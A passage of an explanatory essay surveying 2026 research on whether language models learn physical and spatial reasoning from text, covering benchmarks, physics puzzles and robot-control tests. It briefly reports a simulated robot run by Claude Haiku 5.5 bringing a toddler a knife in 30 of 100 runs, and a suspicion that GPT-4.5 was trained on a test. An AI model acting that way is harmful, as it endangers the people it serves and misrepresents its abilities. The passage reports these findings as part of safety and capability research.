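- In another poll by Opper, Claude Opus 4.7 voted to walk, then reached the opposite conclusion in its explanation. Its successor, Opus 4.8, voted to drive in Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll*.

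The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the model. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times under each of several conditions. It was never right when given only the question, right 30% of the time when the prompt included details about the user's car and where it was parked, and right 85% of the time when the prompt made it set out the situation, the task, the action and the result before answering. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Sonnet 4.6 got 100 out of 100 with the same four-part instruction alone, but between 0% and 30% when that instruction was part of a long prompt like those companies use in their products.

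So the models did not lack the fact that a car has to be at the car wash. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) found the same on a larger scale with 1,145 requests that conceal an impossibility, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or using a lighter 50 metres under water. Each request also contains numbers that invite a calculation. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of 12 models, but it identified the problem and declined to comply in only 54.8% of cases. Eight models scored below 30%. In cases where a model had identified the problem but complied anyway, it could often supply the relevant fact when asked about it without the surrounding task.

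These percentages weaken the car wash example as evidence about the limits of text. The models fail to apply a fact they know when it is relevant, and multimodal models, which have trained on many pictures of cars, make the same mistake. The percentages don't measure how often models make such mistakes in everyday use, because Wu and colleagues kept rewriting the requests until a strong model failed them.

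### Changing one fact at a time

A model that answers "drive" may have recognised that the car has to be at the car wash, or it may simply favour driving. To distinguish the two, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, also ask about going to the car wash to buy a gift card. That trip doesn't require the car, so someone 50 metres away should walk.

They first examined seven models whose internal probabilities anyone can calculate. For each distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, they computed

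*s* = log *p*(walk) − log *p*(drive),

which is positive when the model prefers walking. For a trip to a coffee shop, *s* should fall as the distance grows. For a car wash, it should be negative at every distance, because walking never gets the car washed. In all seven models, the car-wash curve instead had nearly the same shape as the coffee curve, only lower. Six models preferred walking at short range and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, gpt-oss-120b, preferred driving throughout, but mainly because it had little preference for walking even when the coffee was 10 metres away.

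This looks like the underlying fault that Marcus described. The model weighed the need for the car against the short distance, when that need should have settled the matter. However, Li and colleagues measured the preference before the model had written any reasoning, and most of the GPT models Horrocks tested got the question right only with reasoning on.

Li and colleagues then wrote 100 pairs of everyday choices in which a small edit reverses the right answer. In one pair, "couch" becomes "lamp", which a person can carry. Ten models answered each version seven times, choosing between two options. For some of these models, the table shows how often they chose the option that the hidden requirement calls for, first when the requirement applied and then when the edit had removed it. A perfect score would be 100% and 0%.

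| | Requirement applies | Requirement removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 88 points |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96% | 12% | 84 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 82 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 61 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 41 points |
| People | 96% | 10% | 87 points |

Claude Opus 4.6 has a perfect score in the first column, but it often answers as if a requirement still applies after the edit has removed it. It would rank first on an ordinary test, which asks only the first kind of question, though it ranks fourth of the ten on the paired test. Prompts that seemed to help on an ordinary test hardly improved the difference. In one case, telling GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions first made it more likely to assume conditions that weren't there.

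The results are mixed for both Marcus and Alexander. The best models score close to people, which is hard to explain by memorisation of published examples, because the researchers wrote new pairs of questions and a model that had memorised "drive" would lose points on the second version. But models still do poorly on questions like the car-wash one, in which some object has to be present. When the question was whether to walk across the street to have new tyres fitted to a car, driving was the average model's answer only 46% of the time. Among the models whose probabilities the researchers calculated, the preference for walking to the car wash did not shrink steadily as model size increased.

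The models' ranking matters more to the dispute about text than their scores do. DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose developers list only text among its pretraining sources, came first, and R1, another text model, came second. Llama 4 Scout, which Meta also trained on images, came last. The models differ in too many other ways for this to measure what images contribute, but a model evidently didn't need to see pictures of couches to do well on these questions. The human score is somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only the questions on which their human raters mostly agreed.

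### What a solved example still refutes

Once a question becomes famous, a model may have seen its answer in training, which makes a right answer hard to interpret. In Scientific American's *You Can Probably Beat ChatGPT at These Math Brainteasers. Here's Why*, ChatGPT solved a light-switch puzzle with the same reasoning that the magazine had printed in 2014. Kentaro Toyama, a computer scientist, said that such successes may show only how much of the logic was already in the training data. A reworded puzzle fooled ChatGPT again.

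Famous questions can also make models look worse than they are. Critics publish the questions that models fail, so the published examples overstate how often models fail in general. And a model may mistake a changed version of a well-known puzzle for the original and give the stock solution, as DeepSeek R1 did in April when it treated the car wash question as a riddle.

A solved example can still refute a claim that no system of a certain kind could ever solve it. LeCun believed nobody had explained what happens to the object on the table, and he said a machine trained on text would never learn it, however large it became. One right answer from a text-only model contradicts that prediction, even if the model found the answer in a transcript of his remark on the podcast, because the transcript is text too.

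A defender of LeCun could narrow the claim to text written before he drew attention to the example. A memorised answer wouldn't refute this version; a model trained only on earlier text would have to get the cup example right, and preferably the jerked table and the toppling glass as well. Historical models such as talkie suit this test because they could hardly have succeeded by reading about LeCun.

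## Spatial and mechanical reasoning in unfamiliar situations

Testers can avoid famous questions by inventing arrangements of objects that nobody has described. Suppose a 30-kilogram child sits on a seesaw 2 metres from the pivot, and a 40-kilogram child sits 1.5 metres from it on the other side. The seesaw balances, because 30 × 2 equals 40 × 1.5. If the heavier child moves 10 centimetres farther from the pivot, that side goes down. Many books state the rule, which is to multiply each weight by its distance from the pivot, but a model still has to apply it to the weights and distances in the new layout. A model that has learned from text only that the heavier side goes down will get many seesaws right but not the balanced one.

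When a tester describes a seesaw problem in words, the model has every weight and distance, so a mistake probably comes from its physics or its arithmetic. If the tester shows a picture instead, a model that knows the balance rule can still fail because it misread the number on a weight.

### Pulleys written out as code

Psychologists have long asked people to judge how much easier a system of pulleys makes it to lift a weight, and Robertson and Wolff (2025) used this problem in *LLM world models are mental*. When a weight hangs from one moving pulley, two lengths of rope hold it up. Without friction, each carries half the weight, so a person pulling the rope needs only half the force, which is a mechanical advantage of 2. Adding a pulley on the ceiling changes the direction of the pull but not the force, so a system of three pulleys, one moving and two fixed, still has an advantage of 2.

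Robertson and Wolff made 810 diagrams of pulley systems, with true mechanical advantages from 1 to 5. They varied details that don't affect the advantage, such as the thickness of the rope and the height of the ceiling, and added stray parts that weren't connected to the system. Then they gave each diagram five times to Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and two versions of GPT-4. The models received the typed commands a computer would use to draw the diagram, with coordinates for every rope, pulley and weight, rather than the drawing itself.

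The models gave the exact answer 23% to 26% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They ignored the rope's thickness and the ceiling's height, and their estimates tended to rise with the true mechanical advantage, mostly because systems with more pulleys usually have a greater advantage. When the researchers controlled for the number of pulleys, only GPT-4o's estimates still rose with the true advantage. The models seem to have been counting pulleys, a reasonable shortcut that fails when a system includes a pulley that only redirects the rope.

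In a second test, the models compared a working system with one made of the same parts scattered at random, and had to pick the one with the greater mechanical advantage. They were right 81% of the time on average, though sometimes for bad reasons. GPT-4's explanation for one correct choice was that the working system had "more pulleys", when both had three. In a third test, the useless system looked properly connected but transferred no force to the weight. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, the only models still available, averaged 51%, no better than chance.

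Robertson and Wolff call the models' use of a world model brittle. The models represented the layout well enough to notice when a system was jumbled, but not well enough to follow a rope and see whether it lifted anything. GPT-4o did best on the first test but worst on the second, whose prompt didn't mention that one system was broken. The researchers take this as a sign that small changes in a task can disrupt whatever representation the model has.

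The study doesn't compare the models with people, and few people could trace a rope through a page of coordinates without sketching it. The models are also old, and none was a reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Nobody appears to have published a retest on newer models.

### Directions, overlaps and hollows

Newer models do much better on tests of simpler spatial relations. *QSTRBench* (Cohn and Blackwell, 2026) contains 1,806 questions about relations such as "north-east of", "overlaps" and "before". Most of the questions give two relations and ask for every possible third. For example, if a church is north-east of a well and the well is due south of a barn, the church could be north-east, due east or south-east of the barn. A model gets credit only if it names all three and nothing else. With nine possible relations there are 511 possible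 answers, so guessing rarely works.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, from January 2024, scored 6%. GPT-5.2, from December 2025 and the newest model in the study, scored 92% when set to reason at length, and it got every compass question right. DeepSeek R1, which was trained only on text, scored 72%. GPT-5.1 scored only 22%, apparently because it reasoned very little. It averaged 24 tokens per question, while GPT-5 averaged more than 4,000 and scored about 90%. If the models were recalling stored answers, the extra reasoning should have made little difference.

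Cohn and Blackwell also tested for recall by replacing the names of the relations with made-up words generated from the letter patterns of *Pride and Prejudice*. This barely affected o1, the only model they could afford to test this way. On one set of eight relations, o1 scored 80% even when they swapped the names. Its score fell to 53% when they used made-up names and replaced the written definitions with small diagrams made of typed characters. Like the pulley systems in code, these diagrams were text, but the model had to work out the layout itself.

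Two weaknesses remained in GPT-5.2. It scored only 78% on a set of 22 relations, some of which involve shapes with hollows. Such relations matter in ordinary life, since tea is inside a cup without being part of it. The score may be low partly because an exact answer can require a long list of relations. GPT-5.2 also struggled with questions about what can happen next when shapes move or change. If two coins of the same size partly overlap, someone can slide one until it exactly covers the other. GPT-5.2 consistently left out that possibility when asked what could follow a partial overlap.

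An earlier paper, *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions* (Cohn and Blackwell, 2025), tested models on 5,760 compass questions set in everyday scenes, such as which way the lake lies from its east shore. The best model scored 92%, compared with 60% for the best one a year before. But accuracy changed with irrelevant details, such as whether the person was hiking or riding a unicycle. GPT-4.5 answered every question correctly on five of the six templates and every question incorrectly on the sixth, so Cohn and Blackwell suspect that it had been trained on the test.

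### The shapes of molecules

Researchers have tested much newer models on a harder problem involving molecules. Parts of a molecule can rotate without changing how its atoms are bonded, so the same molecule can take many shapes, some more stable than others. In *Human Language Shapes the Emerging Physical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Semakin, Losev and colleagues (2026) gave 28 models the coordinates of every atom in 30 shapes of each of 27 molecules, and asked them to rank each molecule's shapes by stability. The models had no tools and weren't told the molecules' names. The researchers checked the rankings against quantum-chemical calculations.

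The score is (*C* − *D*)/(*C* + *D*), where *C* is the number of pairs of shapes the model ordered correctly and *D* the number it ordered incorrectly. Random ranking scores 0. Most models from 2024 and early 2025 scored close to 0, but Claude Opus 5 scored 0.61 and GPT-6 Astra scored 0.67, meaning it ordered about five pairs in six correctly. Force fields, the approximate formulas chemists use to calculate a molecule's energy, scored between 0.23 and 0.93.

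A shortcut explains part of this success. A hydrogen bond is an attraction between a hydrogen atom on one part of a molecule and, usually, an oxygen or nitrogen atom on another. Shapes with more of these bonds are generally more stable, and this rule held for 89% of the pairs whose shapes had different numbers of them. Astra ordered almost all of the pairs that followed the rule correctly. On the 90 pairs that broke it, Astra scored −0.72, which means it put about six in seven in the wrong order.

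Semakin and colleagues argue that the models' physical understanding reflects the language chemists use. Models did best on molecules whose rankings they explained by mentioning the hydrogen bond, a well-defined concept with a name and a typical strength. They did worse where stability depends on strain spread around a ring of atoms, which chemists have no equally precise way to describe. The researchers compare this to linguistic relativity, the idea that people's language shapes how they think. It also resembles reporting bias, since in both cases a model's knowledge depends on what writers found easy or worthwhile to put into words.

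The evidence for this explanation is suggestive but not strong. Anyone who relied on the hydrogen-bond rule would get the 90 exceptions wrong. One of the force fields, a formula that isn't trained on text, also did little better than chance on them. When the researchers removed the chemical hints from the prompt, one model mentioned hydrogen bonds less but ranked the shapes about as well as before.

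The remaining 2,997 pairs have equal numbers of hydrogen bonds, so the rule can't help with them, and on these Astra did as well as the same force field. Astra probably didn't recall the answers, because the researchers had rotated the molecules so that the coordinates no longer matched published ones, and models asked to recall the published energies did badly. Astra also trained on images, which can include drawings of molecules, but people can't learn how molecules twist by touch. They learned about molecules from instruments and calculations, and wrote down what they found. Critics of text have a stronger case with cups and tables, because people learn a great deal about these by touch and don't bother to write it down.

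### Levers in pictures

Mak, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PhysicsMind*, tested 22 models on real and simulated scenes involving the centre of mass, levers and Newton's first law. They report accuracies from 25%, about chance, to 85%, though their results also include a score of 15% for GPT-4o mini. GPT-5 scored 70% on the centre of mass, 76% on levers and 78% on Newton's first law. One scene resembles the tablecloth trick, with paper pulled quickly from under an object. On questions about Newton's first law, GPT-5 was right 95% of the time about whether the object was stable but only 60% of the time about its position.

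Mak and colleagues found two common kinds of mistake. Models misread small visual details, such as the number on a weight, and then compared the wrong quantities. They also skipped reasoning steps, for instance by comparing the weights of two objects without checking whether both were on the lever. This second kind would be a mistake even in a written question.

GPT-5's scores on centre-of-mass questions suggest that sight matters a good deal. It got 70% with real scenes and 35% with simulated versions, although the physics is the same in both. Somebody who understood balance and could see both pictures clearly should do about equally well on each. Several other commercial models also did worse on the simulated scenes, perhaps because photographs are more common than simple computer drawings in their training data. To separate sight from physics properly, a tester would describe the same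 lever to the same model in words.

Training on video doesn't guarantee success either. Mak and colleagues had seven video generators continue a scene with a lever, and even the best generator's videos ended with the lever in the right position only 48% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. LeCun might have predicted this, since he objects to training systems to predict pixels. Still, the result shows that a system can produce convincing video without having learned how a lever works.

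### Trial and error with blocks

If neither text nor pictures are enough, a model may have to act and see what happens. Psychologists have long argued that children learn physics by handling things. In *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can learn this way, using towers of two to four blocks in a physics simulator. Their main model, Qwen3-VL, has 8 billion weights and accepts both text and images.

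One version of the model learned by trial and error. It saw a picture of a tower with one block out of place, gave the distance to move the block, and received a score. If the tower was stable, the score was 20 × *e*^(−*d*²), where *d* is the distance from the best position, so a perfect move earned 20 and a move one unit off earned about 7. The model made 16 attempts at each of 10,000 pictures, or about 160,000 in total. A second version learned to copy the right answers. The researchers then tested both versions on the task the models had practised and on closely related ones.

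| Practised task | Tested on | Trial and error | Copying answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre the top block | Same task | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Centre the top block | Centre a block on the floor | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Move a floor block sideways and up | Same task | 17.3 | 19.9 |
| Move a floor block sideways and up | Move it sideways only | 5.4 | 19.3 |

Both versions mastered what they practised, but little of it carried over to new tasks. The models completely failed to centre a block on the floor, which is the same problem as centring one on top of a tower, only with larger distances. Neither method was consistently better at transferring skills. Copying did far better in the last row, though the trial-and-error version's 5.4 is low partly because it kept giving two numbers when the task asked for one.

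Whether a tower will stand depends on how far the top block is off centre, which the models had learned to correct. But after that practice, the copying version judged stability correctly only 62% of the time and the trial-and-error version 62% or 79% (the paper gives both figures), where guessing would give 50%. On photographs of real wooden towers, no version scored above 60%, which was below the human average.

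This is a problem for the view that interaction supplies what text lacks. In LeCun's example, babies learn something general about falling by dropping their toys. These models made far more attempts than any baby but learned to answer only one kind of question. Trial and error also had no clear advantage over copying. The models already had the facts they needed, since a probe could read both the block's position and the tower's stability from their internal activity before the extra training began. (The pictures may have made this easy, because a few pixels were enough to show whether a tower was stable.) But the models couldn't use those facts in a slightly different task.

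The result is also some evidence against the intermediate view that wide reading plus a little experience is enough. Qwen3-VL had been trained on a great deal of text and many images, but practice with one set of blocks didn't prepare it for another.

However, giving a distance and getting a score is a very limited kind of interaction. In the main experiment, the model never saw the result of its move. The researchers also tried showing it two earlier moves and their results, but the skill it learned this way didn't carry over to the single-picture task either. The models were small, with at most 32 billion weights, and nearly all the practice was on one task at a time. More encouragingly, an older Qwen model that had practised moving blocks then learned to judge stability from fewer examples than one that hadn't, so it had apparently learned something that it couldn't use straight away.

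### Writing the physics down as a program

A model that can't picture what will happen may still be able to calculate it. Suppose someone jerks a table with a cup on it. The coefficient of friction is 0.3, and the table accelerates at 5 metres per second squared for a fifth of a second, then keeps moving at a steady 1 metre per second. A model with access to a computer could proceed like this:

1. It writes a program that contains the law of friction, which says that the table can accelerate the cup by at most 0.3 × 9.8, or 2.94 metres per second squared.
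2. The program moves time forward a thousandth of a second at a time and updates the speed and position of the table and the cup. The cup speeds up at 2.94 metres per second squared until it is moving as fast as the table.
3. The model runs the program and reads off the result. The cup ends up about 7 centimetres further back on the table than it started, so it falls off if it was standing 5 centimetres from the back edge.

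Many systems use a simulator that people have already built. *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (Memery and Subr, 2026) describes one such system from 2022, Mind's Eye. It ran a simulation and gave the outcome to a language model before the model answered a physics question. The paper also cites systems in which a language model writes code to predict how an environment will behave.

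A simulator's raw output is hard to use because it lists the position of every object at every moment. Memery and Subr had a language model write small programs that turn this output into a list of events, such as "ball collision" or "cushion rebound". They then had models play pool in a simulator, with up to ten attempts to pot a particular ball. Qwen-3.6, with 27 billion weights, succeeded 49% of the time when it got pictures of what each shot had done, and 86% to 87% of the time when it got only the opening picture and the list of events. The physics was the same in both cases, so much of the trouble must have been in reading the pictures. In a harder game, where the model has to place a ball so that two other objects end up touching, the list of events raised success from 13% to only about 22%.

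Whether this counts as physical knowledge gained from text depends mainly on who put the physics into the program. If engineers wrote the simulator, most of the knowledge is theirs, and the model contributes by understanding the question and the result. This was largely the case in Tenenbaum's experiment with the bumped table. But if a text-only model writes the law of friction into the program, it is using something it read, much as an engineer does when calculating whether a bridge will hold. The program also fits LeCun's definition of a world model.

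Simulation relies on formal calculation, whereas intuitive physics means predicting roughly what will happen without one. Somebody also has to measure quantities such as the friction between a particular cup and table, and the model must first describe the scene correctly. Simulation therefore helps most when a question already comes with numbers, and much less with a task like kneading dough, where nobody knows the numbers and the baker has to respond at once.

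### Which failures remain

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, February 2026) surveys research on models' mistakes. For physical questions posed in words, it lists poor knowledge of objects' size, weight and softness, of relations such as "above" and "inside", of simple laws such as gravity, and of what people can do with an object. Song, Han and Goodman call these failures fundamental because the models lack experience of the physical world. But most of the studies they cite tested models from 2021 to 2024. They call for researchers to collect known failures and retest each new generation of models on them, but nobody appears to have done this yet for the failures in the survey.

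Other tests suggest that models have largely overcome many of their earlier failures on problems posed in words. GPT-5.2's compass answers are one example. Leading models also now answer nearly all the questions in Humanity's First Exam correctly on a single try, though few of those questions are about physics. According to the survey, o1 and o3-mini also struggled with formal physics problems, but a Gemini agent has since got a perfect score on the theory part of the 2025 International Physics Olympiad. Better training and longer reasoning should not have removed so many of these failures if they were fundamental in the survey's sense. Images may have helped some of these models, but DeepSeek R1 did fairly well on spatial relations without any.

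Failures with pictures have lasted longer. The survey lists miscounted objects and misjudged positions, which were still among the most common errors of the leading models in November 2026. Models also still fail to use facts they know, as when they recommend walking to the car wash to someone who wants to wash a car.

There is no recent evidence on whether models can reason about mechanical systems whose parts have to be connected in the right way. Robertson and Wolff kept their pulley diagrams off the internet so that models could not train on them. Other researchers can request the diagrams and could repeat the test on a current model.

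## Whether general intelligence must include acting in the physical world

A person can calculate on paper how much a set of pulleys helps, but they need their hands to thread the rope. In July 2026 Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine-learning researcher at New York University, said that AI systems already beat most people on most problems that a person could solve on paper. LeCun replied that no robot can do the tasks that a ten-year-old can do when first asked.

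Both statements may be true, since they concern different abilities. The disagreement is over which of these abilities an intelligence needs to count as "general", and whether text could be enough largely depends on the answer. A text-only model can take any written test, but it can't attempt LeCun's test on its own.

### What each standard asks for

People do law, engineering design and most of science largely with symbols, which is the main reason to accept the paper standard. A person paralysed from the neck down can't clear a table, but nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) define intelligence by four properties: motivation, the ability to predict, an understanding of causes, and learning from experience. They argue that an agent without a body can have all four if its symbols are grounded,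 and they imagine a language model that acts in a digital environment. Such an agent could write a program, run it and learn when it crashes. On this view, LeCun is right that intelligence needs grounding, but wrong if he thinks only a body can provide it.

However, the paper standard favours text because it counts only problems that can be written down, which are the ones a system is most likely to learn to solve from text. The paralysed person may also remember how a full cup feels, and can tell a helper how to carry it.

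LeCun's standard is closer to the everyday idea of a capable person, who can cook, drive and mend things. In ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026), Martin Hebert, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, points out that chatbots can't pick up a coffee mug. He adds that someone who wakes with a sore knee walks a little differently without thinking about it. LeCun made a similar argument in Seoul in October, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). He said nobody has built a fully self-driving car, yet any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice. He granted that next-word prediction works very well for programming and mathematics.

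The comparison with a ten-year-old is somewhat unfair to the robot. LeCun estimates that a small child is awake about 4,000 hours a year, and at that rate a ten-year-old has had some 40,000 hours of practice with a body. Even a child who is new to the chore already knows how to grasp, pour and walk. The comparison also tests the robot's hardware, since a system that understood the chore perfectly would still fail if its fingers were too clumsy or its commands arrived too late. A tester could separate understanding from dexterity by having the system watch a kitchen through a camera and direct a helper who follows its instructions exactly.

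### Mathematics without hands

Physical skill does not have to come first, since several systems in 2026 could do advanced mathematics while failing at household chores. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, about how hard it is for computers to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction, according to computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026).

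These results are strong evidence that advanced abstract ability can come before physical skill, but weaker evidence that text alone produces it. OpenAI's public models are trained on images, audio and video as well as text, and with reinforcement learning. The images may not have mattered much, at least for school competitions. DeepSeekMathV2 reached gold-medal level on olympiad problems in 2025, and DeepSeek's general models, R1 and V4, were trained on text.

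Mathematics is also the subject in which a learner can get furthest by reading, because the definitions are complete on the page, proofs are texts, and a computer can check them. LeCun can therefore accept all of these proofs and still hold that text doesn't teach enough about how physical objects such as cups and tables behave.

### Einstein's lift

Physics is a harder test for text, because a theory has to fit a world outside the page. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, argues that current language models could not have invented general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Tom Zahavy works at Google DeepMind. He borrows three kinds of inference from the philosopher Charles Peirce. Deduction applies a rule to a case, induction finds a rule in many cases, and abduction proposes an explanation for a surprising result. The argument runs as follows:

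1. Induction could not have produced the theory, because hardly any data called for it. Experiments had confirmed to one part in a billion that an object's inertial mass, its resistance to acceleration, equals its gravitational mass, which determines how hard gravity pulls it. The one known anomaly was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, and scientists blamed an undiscovered planet. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no error left to reduce.
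2. Deduction could not have produced it either, because deduction starts from axioms and Einstein needed new ones. Zahavy allows that a modern language model, given Einstein's assumptions, could plausibly derive the rest. It might even catch the mistake that cost Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann two years.
3. Einstein found the new axiom by imagining a physical experience. A person falling from a roof feels no gravity. A physicist in a closed lift that accelerates through empty space sees everything he releases drop to the floor at the same rate. Einstein concluded that, locally, acceleration and gravity are equivalent.
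4. Language models have no sensory experience to imagine with, so they can't make this jump. Zahavy proposes giving them a simulated world to act in. Watching a video of a lift would not be enough, because the system must be able to cut the cable and see what happens.

The third step is the weakest. If the lift accelerates at *a*, every released object appears to fall at *a*, because the object keeps its speed while the floor catches up with it. Under gravity, an object falls at (*m*ₐ/*m*ᵢ)*g*, where *m*ₐ is its gravitational mass and *m*ᵢ its inertial mass, so all objects fall alike only because the two masses are equal. Someone who had read enough physics by 1907 could have written down both facts. The hard part was suspecting that the similarity was no coincidence, and it isn't clear why that requires a body. Zahavy quotes Einstein as saying that words seemed to play no role in his thinking,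 but there may have been another way to reach the same idea.

Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, describe two such replies. Zheng-Xin points out that Richard Feynman later derived Einstein's equations from quantum theory largely by deduction, though Feynman already knew what result he was aiming for. Farmer argues that recognising two separately developed structures as the same thing can be done without physical interaction, and that Einstein's insight may have been of this kind.

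Balani and Panda's counterexample is Max Planck, who proposed in 1900 that matter exchanges radiation energy in units of *E* = *hν*, where *ν* is the frequency and *h* a constant. Classical physics implied that a hot object would radiate infinite energy at high frequencies. Planck removed the infinity by changing an assumption in the mathematics, without having to imagine any bodily sensation. He was trying to account for new measurements of the spectrum, although Balani and Panda write that he had no dataset to compress. Those measurements don't help Zahavy's argument, because they were numbers that anyone could read.

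Balani and Panda still doubt that language models can make such leaps, for a different reason. They argue that an error has no consequences for a model with fixed weights, so nothing forces the model to abandon a rule. This may be true while a model is answering a question, but during training, errors do change the weights.

Zahavy limits his proposal about physical simulation to the physical sciences, so the mathematical proofs of 2026 don't refute it. They are harder to reconcile with his broader claim that language models are structurally incapable of the jump, although he could reply that even an inventive proof starts from existing axioms. A direct test would be to train a strong model only on text from before 1907, when Einstein had his idea, and see whether it could find the equivalence. Existing models trained on historical text are far too weak for this.

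### Language models in control of robots

How well a language model controls a robot depends heavily on how much of the movement it has to work out. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in July, tested general chat models without robotics training on several robot bodies. In one test, a model moved a simulated arm around a kitchen by giving seven numbers for each movement. After every movement it received camera images and readings from force sensors in the gripper, but never the objects' coordinates. The models completed tasks such as putting a plate on the stove between 0% and 5.5% of the time. Newer models usually got further before they failed.

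Legged robots were harder still, and no model got a collapsed humanoid to stand up. The researchers paused the simulation while the models worked, because controlling these robots in real time takes about 83 commands a second and the models could produce only one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. The models did much better when they gave directions to a pretrained controller, a separate network that turned those directions into joint movements. Even so, a model supervising a controller for the arm generally did worse than the controller alone. The strongest models helped only on tasks the controller couldn't do by itself.

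Four months later, models could do much more. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each model worked as a coding agent, writing and running programs to control a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, the model had five practice episodes. It was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts, and could keep only the notes and code it had written during practice.

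The robot had to play a melody on a toy piano, deliver checkmate on a chessboard, add a number on an abacus, and fit a part onto a cart on a conveyor. It also had to carry a box to a shelf, load a dishwasher, fill a washing machine, pour water through a coffee dripper, water plants, and walk to a goal without moving a package. In the pouring task, it had to get at least 150 millilitres through the dripper and spill no more than 5%.

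GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra succeeded in every episode of the piano, abacus and conveyor tasks, and every model completed the walk every time. These four tasks account for 40 of Astra's successes. In the other six tasks, it succeeded in 21 of 60 episodes. Across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

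Loading a dishwasher and doing laundry are the kind of chores that LeCun's ten-year-old can do. They are harder for a robot than pushing piano keys or abacus beads, which stay put, because a plate has to go in at the right angle and a shirt changes shape as the robot lifts it. But laundry may not be a permanent barrier. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports tests in which the robotics company XDOF ran each of 16 tasks 30 times on real two-armed robots. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6% of the time, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time. The newer model unfolded a T-shirt, which earlier models had failed to do in 143 attempts.

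These gains may not come from general training. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks robot-control systems by their results on many tests. Models that write code well usually control robots well too, but GPT-6.2 Astra rates 382 points above what its coding scores predict, which gives it about nine-to-one odds of beating a model at the predicted level. Playground, which evaluates robot models for developers, believes that AI companies have begun training their models specifically for robots, though its public data can't confirm this. If it is right, the latest scores don't show what a model can do without robot training, and the July study is better evidence of that.

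Some failures occurred because the model didn't use knowledge it had. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes simulated tests in which a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly and failed to lift it. When told to grasp the handles, the model lifted the pot with both hands. Plenty of text explains what pot handles are for, so this failure resembles the car wash problem more than a gap in the written record.

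Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, found a similar gap when they tested five Claude models on six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved safely when the situations were described in text. When they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so these rates don't represent everyday use. The results still show that a system can respond safely to a written description and fail when it has to act, which is the difference between Wilson's standard and LeCun's.

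### What robot data adds

Systems trained on robot data show how much nonverbal data a language model needs before it can move objects reliably. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes an early example, Google's RT-2 of 2023. Google's researchers further trained a language model that could already interpret images on 130,000 robot demonstrations, so that when given a request and a camera image, it produced the position and rotation of a gripper. The largest version could give one to three commands a second, too slow for many tasks. More recent systems are reliable at narrower work. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports that a humanoid robot running the company's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success.

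General models have not made robot training unnecessary. In the tests with the cooking pot, four of them beat robot-trained systems at following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to a dedicated robot system at tasks such as opening doors and pouring. Combining general models with robot-trained systems can help. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026), Astra chose targets and prepared the robot's position while a robot-trained system carried out movements, and the pair succeeded in 48% of a set of simulated tasks. The pair used about 12 million tokens per attempt, compared with 23 million when Astra controlled the robot directly. Astra alone struggled to coordinate the fingers of a robot hand around an object.

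The extra data doesn't have to include touch. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the test's designer says he had expected robots to need force sensors to insert a key or spread peanut butter, but the company Physical Intelligence managed both with cameras and more demonstrations. He says a person typically guides the robot through a task hundreds of times before a model learns it. This supports the intermediate view that a robot can get much of what it needs from reading and the rest from experience, but hundreds of demonstrations per task is more than "a little" experience. A ten-year-old has had far more practice overall, but doesn't need hundreds of demonstrations for each new chore.
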